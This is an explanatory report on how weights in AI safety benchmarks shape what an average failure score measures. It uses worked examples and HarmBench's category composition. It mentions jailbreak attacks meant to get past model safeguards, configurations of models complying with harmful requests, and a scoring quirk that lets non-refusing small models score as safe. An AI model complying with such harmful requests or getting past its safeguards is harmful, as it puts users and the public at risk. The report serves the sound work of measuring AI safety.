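# How item and task weights determine what a safety benchmark measures

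## What is an average safety score an estimate of?

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how an AI system behaves when a user asks for something harmful, or when the system has a chance to do harm itself. Its makers write or collect a set of prompts, often hundreds or thousands, run a model on each one and judge each response safe or unsafe. They then average the judgements and publish a single figure, such as 14 percent of responses unsafe. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) note that people rely on fixed tests of this kind for release decisions, marketing, procurement guidelines and public policy, among other things, but doubt that the tests reveal much about the safety of systems in real use. Part of the difficulty is that an average depends on how much each prompt counts, so two different averages of the same responses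 can both be correct answers to different questions.

### The weighted average

An item is one test prompt or task together with its scoring rule. Benchmark makers usually sort items into categories by type of harm, such as fraud, self-harm or privacy. Write xᵢ for the model's result on item i. On most benchmarks xᵢ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one: Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent rely on pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only measure. An evaluator who runs each prompt several times can instead set xᵢ to the share of runs that went wrong. The failure rate is the share of items, or of runs, on which the model behaves unsafely. The aggregate score, the single number that ends up in the announcement, is

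S = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with Σ wᵢ = 1,

where the weight wᵢ is the share that item i contributes. A low S is good here. Some benchmarks publish the share of safe answers, 1 − S, and the same reasoning applies to them.

The ordinary mean is the special case wᵢ = 1/n, where n is the number of items, so it is misleading to call it unweighted, as people often do. When the items are grouped by category, the formula becomes S = Σ Wₖfₖ, where fₖ is the failure rate within category k and Wₖ is the combined weight of that category's items. Under the ordinary mean, Wₖ is nₖ/n, the category's share of the prompts. A team that writes 80 prompts about fraud and 20 about self-harm therefore gives fraud four times the weight of self-harm, whether or not anyone on the team thought of it as a decision.

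### One set of results, two true answers

Suppose a model fails on 4 of those 80 fraud prompts (5 percent) and on 10 of the 20 self-harm prompts (50 percent). Suppose also that these are the model's exact failure rates for all requests of the two types, so there is no sampling error. The ordinary mean is 14 failures in 100, or 14 percent.

Now two organisations consider using the model. A bank expects 99 percent of the harmful requests it receives to concern fraud, and a telephone helpline adding a chat service expects 90 percent to concern self-harm. From the same test results, the bank should expect a failure rate of 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 50 = 5.45 percent on harmful requests, and the helpline should expect 0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 50 = 45.5 percent. The published 14 percent is right for a deployment in which exactly 80 percent of harmful requests concern fraud, which neither organisation expects.

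In statistics, an estimand is the quantity in the world that a reported number is meant to estimate. The bank and the helpline have different estimands because they have different target populations, meaning the sets of situations the score is supposed to cover and their relative shares. This vocabulary comes largely from medicine. *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US Food and Drug Administration's edition of an international guideline, separates the estimand from the estimator (the method of calculation) and the estimate (the number that results). Under the guideline, investigators should start from the clinical question, derive the estimand from it, and only then decide how to collect and analyze the data. Benchmark practice often reverses this order, with someone averaging the results on existing prompts and readers deciding afterwards what question the average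 answers.

### The four parts of an estimand

*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) adapts the clinical guideline to machine learning. An evaluator who follows this approach specifies the population, the handling of data, the metric, and the aggregation.

The population is the range of situations the evaluation should cover. Binette and Reiter use the example of a 494-item benchmark that tests whether language models follow formatting instructions. Its population is only implied, so it is whatever the 494 items happen to represent. They judge the resulting estimand too vague to support a general ranking, since two of the models they compare switch order between the easy and the hard questions.

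Data handling covers how the evaluator obtains the data and treats awkward cases. In earlier work on identifying patent inventors, Binette's team had human annotators correct the system's own predictions. The annotators tended to favour the predictions they were shown, so the study measured the gap between the predictions and a version with only the sufficiently obvious mistakes corrected. Binette and Reiter now think the study should have declared that gap as its estimand, rather than treating the bias as a caveat. In safety benchmarks, a provider's filter may cut a response short, or an automatic judge may return no usable verdict. An evaluator who drops such items measures something different from one who counts them as safe.

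The metric, the rule that turns a response into xᵢ, can have a very large effect on the score. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open models on five benchmarks that all derive their harm categories from AI providers' usage policies, and scored every prompt set with every benchmark's scoring method. They generated each response once and reused it, so on a given prompt set only the scoring could differ. On the prompts from the benchmark ForbiddenQuestions, its own scorer marked 97 percent of responses unsafe, while other scorers marked about 45, 35, 29 and 12 percent of the same responses unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, whereas the scorer that gave 12 percent, from JailbreakBench, requires specific harmful details. No choice of weights can reconcile these figures, because the scorers assign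 different values of xᵢ to the same responses.

Aggregation combines many results into one, and the weights are applied at this step. Binette and Reiter hold that no aggregation is the single true one, that the choice is always subjective, and that evaluators should be open with readers about it. This is a fair description of trading off unlike goals, but it overstates the freedom of an evaluator who has already chosen a population. Once the bank has decided to measure its failure rate over its own mix of harmful requests, that mix fixes the weights at 0.99 and 0.01.

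### Weights as a choice of population

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) argues that choosing evaluation weights essentially means choosing which distribution of problems to average over. The paper is a statistical study of the evaluation group METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. METR's tasks come in families of related tasks, and the study compares three ways to weight them. Equal-task weighting targets a task drawn at random, so a family of 100 tasks counts 100 times as much as a family of one. Equal-family weighting targets a family drawn at random, so the two families count the same. METR uses an intermediate rule that divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so the larger family counts ten times as much. This is a sensible enough compromise, but it is harder to name a real situation in which tasks would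 arrive in those proportions.

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, works through a similar case with SWE-bench, which tests AI systems on 500 software repair tasks from several code repositories. Two leading entries solved 79.2 and 78.8 percent of the tasks. Those figures show which entry solved more tasks overall. To find out which does better when every repository matters equally, an evaluator has to compute each entry's success rate within each repository and average the rates, which statisticians call direct standardisation. In general, the evaluator replaces the benchmark's category shares with the target population's shares and leaves the category results unchanged, as the bank and the helpline did above. Huang adds that every category with weight in the target must contain results for every system being compared. If results are missing, reweighting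 cannot supply them, and the evaluator must either model them or narrow the claim.

Medical statisticians met the same fork in trials that assign whole hospitals, schools or villages to a treatment. An analyst can average over patients or over hospitals. According to *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, the two averages are distinct estimands, and they can diverge when outcomes or treatment effects depend on the size of the hospital, for instance because large hospitals have different staffing. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus extension of the clinical guideline, accordingly treats the weighting of individuals and clusters as part of the estimand's definition. For a benchmark the condition has an exact form. With K categories, the ordinary mean minus the equal-category mean is

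Σ (nₖ/n − 1/K) fₖ,

which equals K times the covariance, across categories, between a category's share of the prompts and its failure rate. If the two are unrelated, the averages agree. In the example the larger category is the one the model handles well, so the ordinary mean (14 percent) falls 13.5 points below the equal-category mean (27.5 percent).

Four weightings cover most of what evaluators use or propose. Equal weighting gives every item, or every category, the same share of the score, so the average is the failure rate on an entry picked at random from the benchmark's list. Difficulty weighting gives a larger share to items that models are likely to fail, which suits a reader who wants to know how a model performs on the hardest tests. Severity weighting sets each item's share by how bad the consequences of a failure would be, so the score estimates how much harm the failures would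 do. Frequency weighting sets it by how often each type of request occurs in real use, so the score estimates how often users will receive an unsafe response. Severity and frequency can also be combined. Safety engineers commonly treat risk as severity times likelihood, and Yu and colleagues urge benchmark makers to do the same.

### The items on the list and all items like them

Even after the weights are set, the population that a score describes is ambiguous. It could be the prompts in the benchmark or a much larger set of similar prompts that nobody has written down. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential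 items similar to those in the set. The same distinction applies to failure rates on a safety benchmark.

The two differ in what can go wrong. Take the 14 failures in 100 as a statement about those 100 prompts alone. Language models produce their answers partly at random, so a borderline prompt may come out differently on a second run, but an evaluator can run every prompt many times and reduce that uncertainty almost to nothing. Take the same 14 percent as a statement about all similar prompts, and a further uncertainty appears: a different hundred might have been easier or harder. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the arithmetic. If the items are independent random draws from a larger population, the variance of the mean is

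(V + R)/n,

where V is the variance between items in the model's average result and R is the average variance between runs on the same item. Running each item m times divides R by m and leaves V untouched. In Miller's worked case, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, a second run cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Past that point only more items help.

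*New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, shows both effects in data from 22 leading language models. Confidence intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy because they allow for the selection of items, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The split between V and R also varies from test to test. The models averaged roughly 83 percent on two sets of reasoning questions, but their results varied more from question to question on the set about reading small tables and more from run to run on the set about logical fallacies. Extra runs would therefore improve the estimate of generalized accuracy more on the fallacies than on the tables.

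Generalized accuracy needs a stated population because "similar" has no meaning without one. Miller describes the larger population as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. This is reasonable for calculating error bars, but people who write safety prompts seldom draw them at random from anything. If nobody states a population, the formula implies one from which the benchmark would be a fair sample. That population has the same accidental mix as the benchmark, which in the example is four parts fraud to one part self-harm. Binette and Reiter endorse a remedy from Davis's 2023 survey of commonsense reasoning tests, which is that benchmark makers should construct their items by a defined and repeatable method. A result would then describe performance on problems with certain known characteristics, rather than only on one particular list.

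### What more items can and cannot cure

A published score can therefore mislead readers because a small sample makes it a poor estimate of its estimand, or because the estimand, however well estimated, is not the quantity they wanted.

In the running example, adding items reduces the sampling error but not the mismatch between the benchmark's mix of items and each organisation's own. By Miller's formula for results of 0 or 1, a mean of 14 percent on 100 independent items has a standard error of √(0.14 × 0.86/100), about 3.5 percentage points, and a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 7 to 21 percent. With 10,000 items in the same four-to-one mix, the interval narrows to between 13.3 and 14.7 percent. The bank's true figure is still 5.45 percent and the helpline's 45.5. Both were outside the first interval and are further outside the second, so the extra 9,900 prompts give the two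 organisations a more precise estimate of a rate that applies to neither.

Even the sampling error shrinks more slowly with added items when the items are closely related. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large when the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage. A safety benchmark that rephrases each harmful request ten times needs the same correction.

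*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much adding tasks can improve the reliability of rankings on 22 benchmarks of AI agents. These benchmarks test capability rather than safety, and the model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. Some models suit some scaffolds better than others. This effect averages out over more scaffolds but not over more tasks, so with the scaffolds actually tested, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of models together with their scaffolds already had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. The benchmarks are therefore more reliable for a buyer who will deploy the complete system than for a researcher comparing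 models.

*Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, argues that larger pools of items and tighter intervals improve the estimate of performance on the benchmark's own distribution, but don't show whether that performance reflects the intended property, such as safety. Its example is a coding test with perfectly stable rankings. The questions came from a tutorial site that the top-scoring models had seen in training, so the scores measure memory.

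Reweighting cannot repair a test like that, but it can correct a wrong mix of categories if the benchmark's makers publish results by category. The helpline can apply its own shares to the two failure rates and get 45.5 percent. Sampling error then matters again, because nine-tenths of the weight falls on 20 self-harm prompts. If the 5 and 50 percent were sample results rather than exact rates, the standard error of the helpline's figure would be about 10 points, nearly three times that of the original mean. Using 80 self-harm prompts instead of 20 would cut the error to about 5 points, while adding a thousand fraud prompts would barely change it.

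## When does changing the weights reverse a ranking?

Suppose the bank and the helpline are now considering a second model. Model A, the one they already know, fails on 5 percent of fraud requests and 50 percent of self-harm requests. Model B fails on 10 percent and 40 percent, and we again treat these rates as exact. On the benchmark's own mix of four parts fraud to one part self-harm, A fails on 14 percent of requests and B on 16 percent, so A ranks as safer. The equal-category mean is 27.5 percent for A and 25 percent for B, which puts B first. The bank should expect a failure rate of 5.45 percent from A and 10.3 percent from B, while the helpline should expect 45.5 percent from A and 37 percent from B. On these figures, the bank should choose A and the helpline should choose B.

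Here, a rank reversal means that changing the weights changes which of two models scores as safer. Binette and Reiter use the term more strictly, only for cases where an evaluation mistakenly ranks the worse model first, judged by the quantity the evaluator wanted to know. By their definition, the published ranking is a reversal for the helpline and correct for the bank.

### The gap in each category

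Let dₖ be B's failure rate minus A's in category k, so that a positive gap means A is safer there. Subtracting one aggregate score from the other gives

S(B) − S(A) = Σ Wₖdₖ.

A ranks as safer when this sum is positive, and B when it is negative. In the example, the gaps are +5 points for fraud and −10 for self-harm. The order depends on the gaps between failure rates, not their levels, so rates of 55 and 60 percent on fraud would have the same effect as 5 and 10 percent.

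Weights are never negative, so if model A is at least as safe as model B in every category, no choice of weights can put B ahead. If each model is safer than the other in at least one category, an evaluator can put either one ahead by giving all the weight to a category where it is safer. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) prove this in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* for any index that adds up weighted components, with national rankings such as the Human Development Index in mind.

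An evaluator with K categories therefore needs K comparisons to learn whether reweighting could reverse a ranking of two models. Trying a few other weightings is a weaker check. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models that imitate survey respondents, scores each model on five components and repeats the ranking under several weightings. A conventional statistical model fitted to the same survey data beat every language model under each weighting. When that statistical model was instead tested on new data, the best language model was level with it under one weighting (0.892 to 0.888) and clearly ahead under another (0.796 to 0.704), so this comparison depends on the weights. The statistical model's lead in the first comparison held under every weighting tried, but only the component scores can show whether it would hold under all possible weightings.

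Comparing models category by category also helps when the categories use different scales. Suppose one category reports a failure rate and another an average harm rating from 1 to 5. Stretching the rating scale can change the weighted averages and so reverse the order of two models, but it doesn't change which model did better in that category. So, as Foster and colleagues point out, a ranking that holds in every category stays the same under any rescaling that preserves order.

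Changing the weights cannot reverse the order of two models that every category ranks the same way. Such pairs are more common when the categories agree more closely. Foster, McGillivray and Seth, in *Composite Indices*, relate the share of these pairs to Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings. With two categories and no ties, tau is the share of pairs that both categories put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the share that reweighting cannot reverse is (1 + τ)/2. That share is 80 percent when tau is 0.6 and 50 percent when tau is zero.

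Whether any weights can reverse a ranking also depends on the list of categories. A may be safer on fraud as a whole but worse on investment scams. An evaluator who splits fraud into subcategories may then find a negative gap, which makes it possible for some weights to reverse a ranking that none could reverse before.

### The break-even weight

When two categories disagree, there is one weight at which the models tie. Let A lead in the first category by d₁ and trail in the second, so that d₂ is negative. The sum is zero when the second category's weight is

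w* = d₁/(d₁ − d₂).

In the running example, the break-even weight is 5/15, or one-third. Any organisation that expects more than a third of its harmful requests to concern self-harm should prefer B. The helpline doesn't need to know its share precisely, because 90 percent is far above the break-even weight. A school that expects between 25 and 40 percent would need a more precise estimate, because that range includes one-third.

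Binette and Reiter report a real case from the benchmark of formatting instructions mentioned earlier. The benchmark tests capability rather than safety, but the same arithmetic applies. They sorted the questions into easy, hard and expert sets of equal size, based on how well a group of language models had done on them. Of two models from 2023, Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88 percent of easy questions and 36 percent of hard ones, and Mistral 7B on 80 and 45 percent. Llama's success rate was therefore 8 points higher on easy questions and 9 points lower on hard ones. In a weighted average of the two sets, the models tie when hard questions have a weight of 8/17, about 47 percent.

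| Weight on hard questions | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75.0% | 71.25% | Llama |
| 47.1% (8/17) | 63.5% | 63.5% | Tie |
| 50% | 62.0% | 62.5% | Mistral |
| 75% | 49.0% | 53.75% | Mistral |

Mistral leads by half a point when equal weight is given to the two sets, which contain about 165 questions each. If the benchmark had 146 hard questions instead of 165, with the success rates unchanged, Llama would lead, even though the benchmark would still be about the same thing.

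Binette and Reiter leave out the expert questions because open models did very badly on them. If both models failed nearly all of them, including them would lower both averages without changing the order. The models tie when the ratio of hard weight to easy weight is 8 to 9, regardless of how much weight goes to a category where they score the same.

### How far the weights must move

With more than two categories there are many sets of weights at which two models tie, and an evaluator may want to know how close the nearest one is. Huang calls this distance the sign-flip radius. In this report's notation, with A ahead under the current weights Wₖ, the radius is

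ρ = min Σ |πₖ − Wₖ|, over all weights π for which Σ πₖdₖ ≤ 0.

The alternative weights πₖ must be non-negative, sum to one, and use only categories in which both models have results. The radius counts any weight moved between categories twice, once where it leaves and once where it enters, so the weight that has to move is half the radius. For example, a radius of 0.25 corresponds to 12.5 percentage points. If A is safer in every category, the radius is infinite.

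The minimum is easy to find by hand. The cheapest way to erase A's lead is to take weight from the category where A leads by most and give it to the category where A trails by most. Each point of weight moved reduces the lead by the difference between those two gaps. If the first category has enough weight to give, the amount to move is

lead/(largest gap − smallest gap).

If A's best category runs out of weight, the evaluator continues with A's next-best category. In the running example, A leads by 2 points under the benchmark's mix, and the gaps of +5 and −10 differ by 15 points. The evaluator therefore has to move 2/15 of the weight, or 13.3 percentage points, which raises self-harm from 20 percent to the break-even third. The radius is 0.267. For Mistral's half-point lead over Llama, the weight to move is 0.5/17, or just under 3 percentage points.

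The size of a lead is a poor guide to how well it will survive reweighting, because a lead left over when large opposing gaps mostly cancel is easier to reverse than an equal lead produced by small gaps. Suppose A were 3 points better than a third model on fraud and 2 points worse on self-harm. Its lead under the benchmark's mix would again be 2 points, but now 40 points of weight would have to move to erase it, since 2 is 40 percent of the two gaps' 5-point total.

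Foster and colleagues measure the same fragility in another way. They mix the original weights with a share ε of any other weights and find the largest ε at which the order still holds. This equals the lead divided by the sum of the lead and the largest gap in the other model's favour. For A and B it is 2/12, about 17 percent. They interpret 1 − ε as the user's confidence in the original weights, so a user who is at least five-sixths confident in the benchmark's weights can keep A ahead of B. In the Human Development Index, many comparisons among the top ten countries had limited robustness by this measure, but a significant proportion of comparisons across all countries held under any weights.

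Huang's distance seems the more practical of the two for a safety benchmark, since an organisation can compare it directly with its own mix of requests. Huang stresses that the distance has no probability attached. Whether 13 points is a large shift depends on which other mixes are plausible, and the bank's and the helpline's are 89 points apart. Some leads are too small to matter even under the original weights. By default, Huang ignores differences below 2 percentage points, and the distance can be calculated using that margin instead of zero. A's lead over B is exactly 2 points, so under that rule any shift in weight towards self-harm would remove it.

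The radius also treats the category gaps as known, but in practice they are estimates. Huang simulated 300 evaluations in which one system was truly better in every category. A rule based only on how far the estimated difference moved under new weights classified 47 of the 300 as sensitive to the weights. A rule that allowed for sampling error correctly identified the stable winner in 99.7 percent of them. Small samples can therefore make a ranking look more dependent on weights than it is.

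### Nominal and effective weight

Leaderboard makers often give component datasets equal weight, believing that all will then count equally. A component's nominal weight is its weight in the averaging formula. Its effective weight is how much it influences the ranking, which depends on both the nominal weight and how much the models differ on that component.

Take three models and two datasets, each with a nominal weight of one-half. The figures are failure rates.

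| Model | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1% | 40% | 20.5% |
| D | 2% | 25% | 13.5% |
| E | 3% | 10% | 6.5% |

The average ranks E first and C last, the same order as dataset 2 and the reverse of dataset 1. C and D differ by 1 point on dataset 1 and 15 points on dataset 2, so dataset 1 would need a nominal weight above 15/16, about 94 percent, to reverse their order. The same threshold applies to the other pairs. Dataset 1 has half the nominal weight but almost no effect on the ranking because it is close to saturation, meaning that nearly every model passes nearly every item.

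Psychometricians in the late 1960s gave the effective weight a definition, which Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, quote in their study of published indices. For component k it is

cov(S, Wₖfₖ)/var(S),

the covariance across models between the aggregate score and the component's contribution to it, divided by the variance of the aggregate score. These weights sum to one. In the table they are about −7 percent for dataset 1 and 107 percent for dataset 2. If the two datasets were uncorrelated and equally weighted, each one's effective weight would be its share of the total variance. With standard deviations of 1 and 10 points, that is about 1 percent and 99 percent.

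Paruolo and colleagues object that an effective weight can be negative and so cannot be a share. They prefer the fraction by which the variance of the index would fall, on average, if the component were held fixed. This fraction is never negative, but it doesn't show whether the index rises or falls with the component. In the table it equals 1 for both datasets, because a model's result on either one determines its average, and a reader could not tell that dataset 1 is negatively related to the average.

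Even when measures have the same spread, correlations between them can give some more influence on the final score than others. Suppose a university dean wants to judge staff equally on publications, teaching and administration, and first rescales the three measures to have the same variance. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the squared correlation with the final score is 0.66 for teaching and for administration, but only 0.23 for publications. In six published indices, including two university league tables, the stated weights hardly ever matched this kind of influence. In most cases, no set of non-negative weights could have produced the importance that the developers had declared.

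AI leaderboards have the same problem. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six capability tests. Across 4,576 models, scores on two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96. Each has a nominal weight of one-sixth, so a third of the average comes from two tests that provide nearly the same information. By Sha and Zhao's measure, all six provide about as much information as 1.7 independent tests. When the researchers drew the weights at random, the top model changed 38 percent of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics test.

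Components can also conflict so strongly that an average represents none of them well. Among 188 selected models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between the mathematics test and MuSR, a reasoning test. No weighted average can have a correlation above 0.42 with both, because the limit is √((1 + r)/2), where r is the correlation between the two tests. In the full set of models the correlation was positive, about 0.5, because larger models tend to do better on both. Effective weights therefore depend on both the benchmark and the set of models, and they can change when new models join the leaderboard even if the formula stays the same.

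*Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) proposes a correction that puts the components on a common scale and multiplies by the inverse of their correlation matrix. The components' squared correlations with the total are then in exactly the intended proportions. The method works, but it suits safety scores badly. Suppose one dataset has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two others, which have a correlation of 0.2 with each other. To give all three equal influence, the formula has to assign the first a negative coefficient, so a model would rank as safer if it failed more often on that dataset.

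Whether unequal effective weights are a defect depends on what the benchmark is meant to estimate. The bank wants to know each model's failure rate on the bank's own mix of requests. If all models do equally well on some part of that mix, that part should not affect the bank's choice, and if the results were rescaled to restore its influence, the scores would no longer estimate that failure rate. Rescaling would cause the same problem for two datasets that rank models alike but cover different harms, since users are exposed to both. Effective weights matter to someone who assumes that equal weight means equal importance. A developer who wanted the two datasets in the table to affect the ranking equally has not achieved that.

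Under some averaging rules, a task's weight depends on the agent's score on it. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in which AI agents speed up software, uses a harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. A score near zero has a very large reciprocal, so it counts heavily. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) calculates each task's share of the total of these reciprocals and finds that an agent's ten worst tasks make up between 58.5 and 82.8 percent of it, compared with 2 percent if all tasks had equal shares. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task made up 33.6 percent. The study accepts that penalising very poor results is reasonable, and safety evaluators might want something similar. But a difference in rank may then come from a handful of tasks that differ from agent to agent, which readers would not expect from the phrase "498 equally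 weighted tasks".

### What unequal weights cost in precision

Reweighting also makes a score less precise when it puts much of the weight on a few items. Take a benchmark of 100 items, of which 80 have weight 1, 15 have weight 8 and 5 have weight 24. The five heaviest items count for 37.5 percent of the score, and one failure among them moves it by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point in an unweighted mean.

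The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a simple measure of the loss, the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ².

The weights in the example sum to 80 + 120 + 120 = 320, and their squares sum to 80 + 960 + 2,880 = 3,920. The effective sample size is 320²/3,920, or about 26, which means the 100 weighted items give an average about as precise as 26 equally weighted items would. At a failure rate of 14 percent, the weighting raises the standard error from 3.5 points to 6.8.

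If the items are independent and their results all have the same variance V, the weighted mean has variance VΣwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)², and an ordinary mean of m items has variance V/m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives Kish's formula. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses the formula to check comparisons of language models and also writes it as a fraction of the sample, 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Only the relative spread of the weights matters, so doubling every weight does not change the result.

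Kish's measure requires independent items, results with equal variance, and weights fixed before anyone sees the results. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting biased survey samples, adds that the usual interpretation assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. Safety benchmarks often don't meet these conditions. Rephrasings of the same harmful request are not independent, and weights based on difficulty or severity are likely to correlate with how often models fail.

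For the helpline, the weights give an effective sample size of about 25. That alone would raise the ordinary mean's standard error to 7 points, but the correct figure for model A is about 10 because the heavily weighted prompts also have the most variable results. Results vary more when a model fails half the time than when it fails one time in twenty.

Weighting can also shrink the standard error when models seldom fail on the heavy items, but the smaller error can be misleading. Suppose a model passes all five of the items with weight 24. Their results don't vary, so under the usual formula they add nothing to the standard error. Yet the model's true failure rate on items of that kind could still be as high as 45 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

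The loss in effective sample size is small in many applications. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reweights test questions to compare language models fairly and reports the effective sample size for 120 comparisons. The median was 90 percent of the actual sample, and only five comparisons fell below half, the lowest at 14 percent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes dashboards that show the effective sample size next to the confidence interval, so users can see when a few observations dominate an estimate. Analysts can also cap the largest weights. This reduces the variance, but the capped weights no longer match the target population, so the score estimates a somewhat different quantity. A benchmark maker who knows the intended weights in advance can avoid this tradeoff by writing prompts in the same proportions. The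 ordinary mean then has the right weights, and the effective sample size is the full 100.

The helpline's weights reverse the published order and put B ahead by 8.5 points. If the failure rates came from a sample of 20 self-harm prompts, and the two models' results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 14 points, and the helpline could not say which model was safer for its users. It would need a little over 200 self-harm prompts for a 95 percent interval around an 8.5-point lead to exclude zero, or fewer if the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. Huang also found that reweighting public leaderboards left close pairs unresolved more often than it reversed them.

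## What weights do safety benchmarks use when none are stated?

Many safety benchmarks publish an average without stating any weights, and readers tend to regard it as unweighted. As noted earlier, most safety benchmarks rely mainly on pass-or-fail proportions, so a category's weight usually depends on its number of prompts. A raw refusal rate therefore weights each category of harm as if it were as common in the world as it is in the benchmark. Yu and colleagues object that raw rates treat all categories as equally prevalent, but this is true only when every category has the same number of prompts. When the numbers differ, the implied prevalences may be even further from the truth than equal ones.

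### Equal weight for what?

An evaluator who wants equal weights still has to decide whether to weight prompts, categories of harm or whole datasets equally. Counting each prompt once gives the failure rate on a prompt drawn at random from the list. Averaging within each category and then across categories gives the failure rate on a prompt drawn at random from a randomly chosen category. Datasets can be averaged in the same way.

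An evaluator can also count every response equally, which gives more weight to prompts that were run more often. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 prompts once each, then reruns the ten with the most doubtful results nine more times each to check them. Those ten prompts now supply 100 of the 190 responses, so pooling the responses raises their combined weight from 10 percent to 53 percent. Averaging the runs of each prompt first keeps their weight at 10 percent.

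*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports results that show the difference between the prompt average and the category average. The study tested three configurations of the language model Mistral-Large on 300 harmful requests in six categories, taken from the benchmark HarmBench. The "Helpful" configuration complied with 35.0 percent of the requests, but the average of its six category rates is 30.2 percent. It complied with 72.3 percent of the misinformation requests, which make up 22 percent of the prompts but count for only a sixth of the category average. It refused nearly all the harassment requests, which make up 8 percent of the prompts and also count for a sixth. Switching to the category average lowers the rates for the other two configurations from 14.0 to 11.2 percent and from 20.7 to 15.8 percent. The order of the three doesn't change, but the gap between these two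 narrows from 6.7 points to 4.6.

### The composition of HarmBench

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies as a guide to assemble *HarmBench*, a set of 510 requests that most reasonable people would not want a public AI system to carry out. Of these, 110 come with an image, and the other 400 are text only and fall into seven categories. The last column of the table gives each category's share of HELM Safety, a larger average in which HarmBench counts for one-fifth.

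| Category | Prompts | Share of HarmBench | Share of HELM Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 100 | 25.00% | 5.00% |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 16.75% | 3.35% |
| Misinformation | 65 | 16.25% | 3.25% |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 16.25% | 3.25% |
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 56 | 14.00% | 2.80% |
| Harassment and bullying | 25 | 6.25% | 1.25% |
| General harm | 22 | 5.50% | 1.10% |

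A plain mean therefore gives requests for copyrighted books and song lyrics almost twice the weight of requests about chemical and biological weapons and illegal drugs. There are probably 100 copyright requests because the benchmark also sorts its prompts by form: 200 plain requests, 100 requests with a passage of context, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. This split is reasonable for testing defences against different kinds of prompt, but it made copyright the largest category of harm. With equal category weights, each category would count for 14.3 percent of the score. The weight of chemical and biological harm would hardly change, copyright would lose almost half its weight, and the two smallest categories would more than double theirs.

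Mazeika and colleagues found that attack success rates, averaged over models, were fairly similar across categories, but that individual models differed substantially in which categories they were weak in. So the category shares have little effect on how unsafe models look as a group, but more on which of two models looks safer.

The copyright prompts also had a different scoring rule in the original benchmark. In the other categories, a clear attempt at the harmful task counts as a failure even if the result is wrong, for example if the malicious code contains errors. For copyright, the response must contain the protected text itself, which a program checks by comparing short overlapping chunks. Small models may be unable to recite a book, so they can score as safe on these prompts, a quarter of the total, even when they don't refuse. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is why the largest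 models had more failures on copyright but not in the other categories.

Some researchers leave out the copyright prompts, which sets their weight to zero. The Mistral-Large study used the other 300. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) used 240 prompts from HarmBench's official test set, and its stated reason for dropping copyright was that even fully safety-trained models did quite badly on those items. That may well be a good reason, but the resulting scores are not comparable with scores on all 400 prompts. Without copyright, chemical and biological harm makes up 18.7 percent of the 300 prompts instead of 14 percent of 400. The "Helpful" configuration of Mistral-Large scored 35 percent on the 300 prompts. With the copyright prompts restored, its score could be anywhere from 26 percent, if it refused them all, to 51 percent, if it complied with them all.

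A reader can correct for the shares by reweighting the category results, as the bank and the helpline did in the earlier example, but only if the categories match the reader's question. HarmBench's categories do not match the bank's question or the helpline's. HarmBench puts fraud and scams under illegal activities, along with theft, violent crime and assistance with suicide, and it puts encouragement of self-harm under harassment and bullying. The bank would need the failure rate for fraud alone, and the helpline would need to combine parts of two categories, so both would have to go back to the individual prompts.

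### The weight of each attack

HarmBench was originally meant to test attacks that try to get past a model's safeguards. For each request, an attack method produces a set of test prompts, and the request's score is the share that succeed. Scoring this way avoids the problem of the ten doubtful prompts above. But Mazeika and colleagues rank models by their average score across attack methods, so the choice of methods becomes another set of weights.

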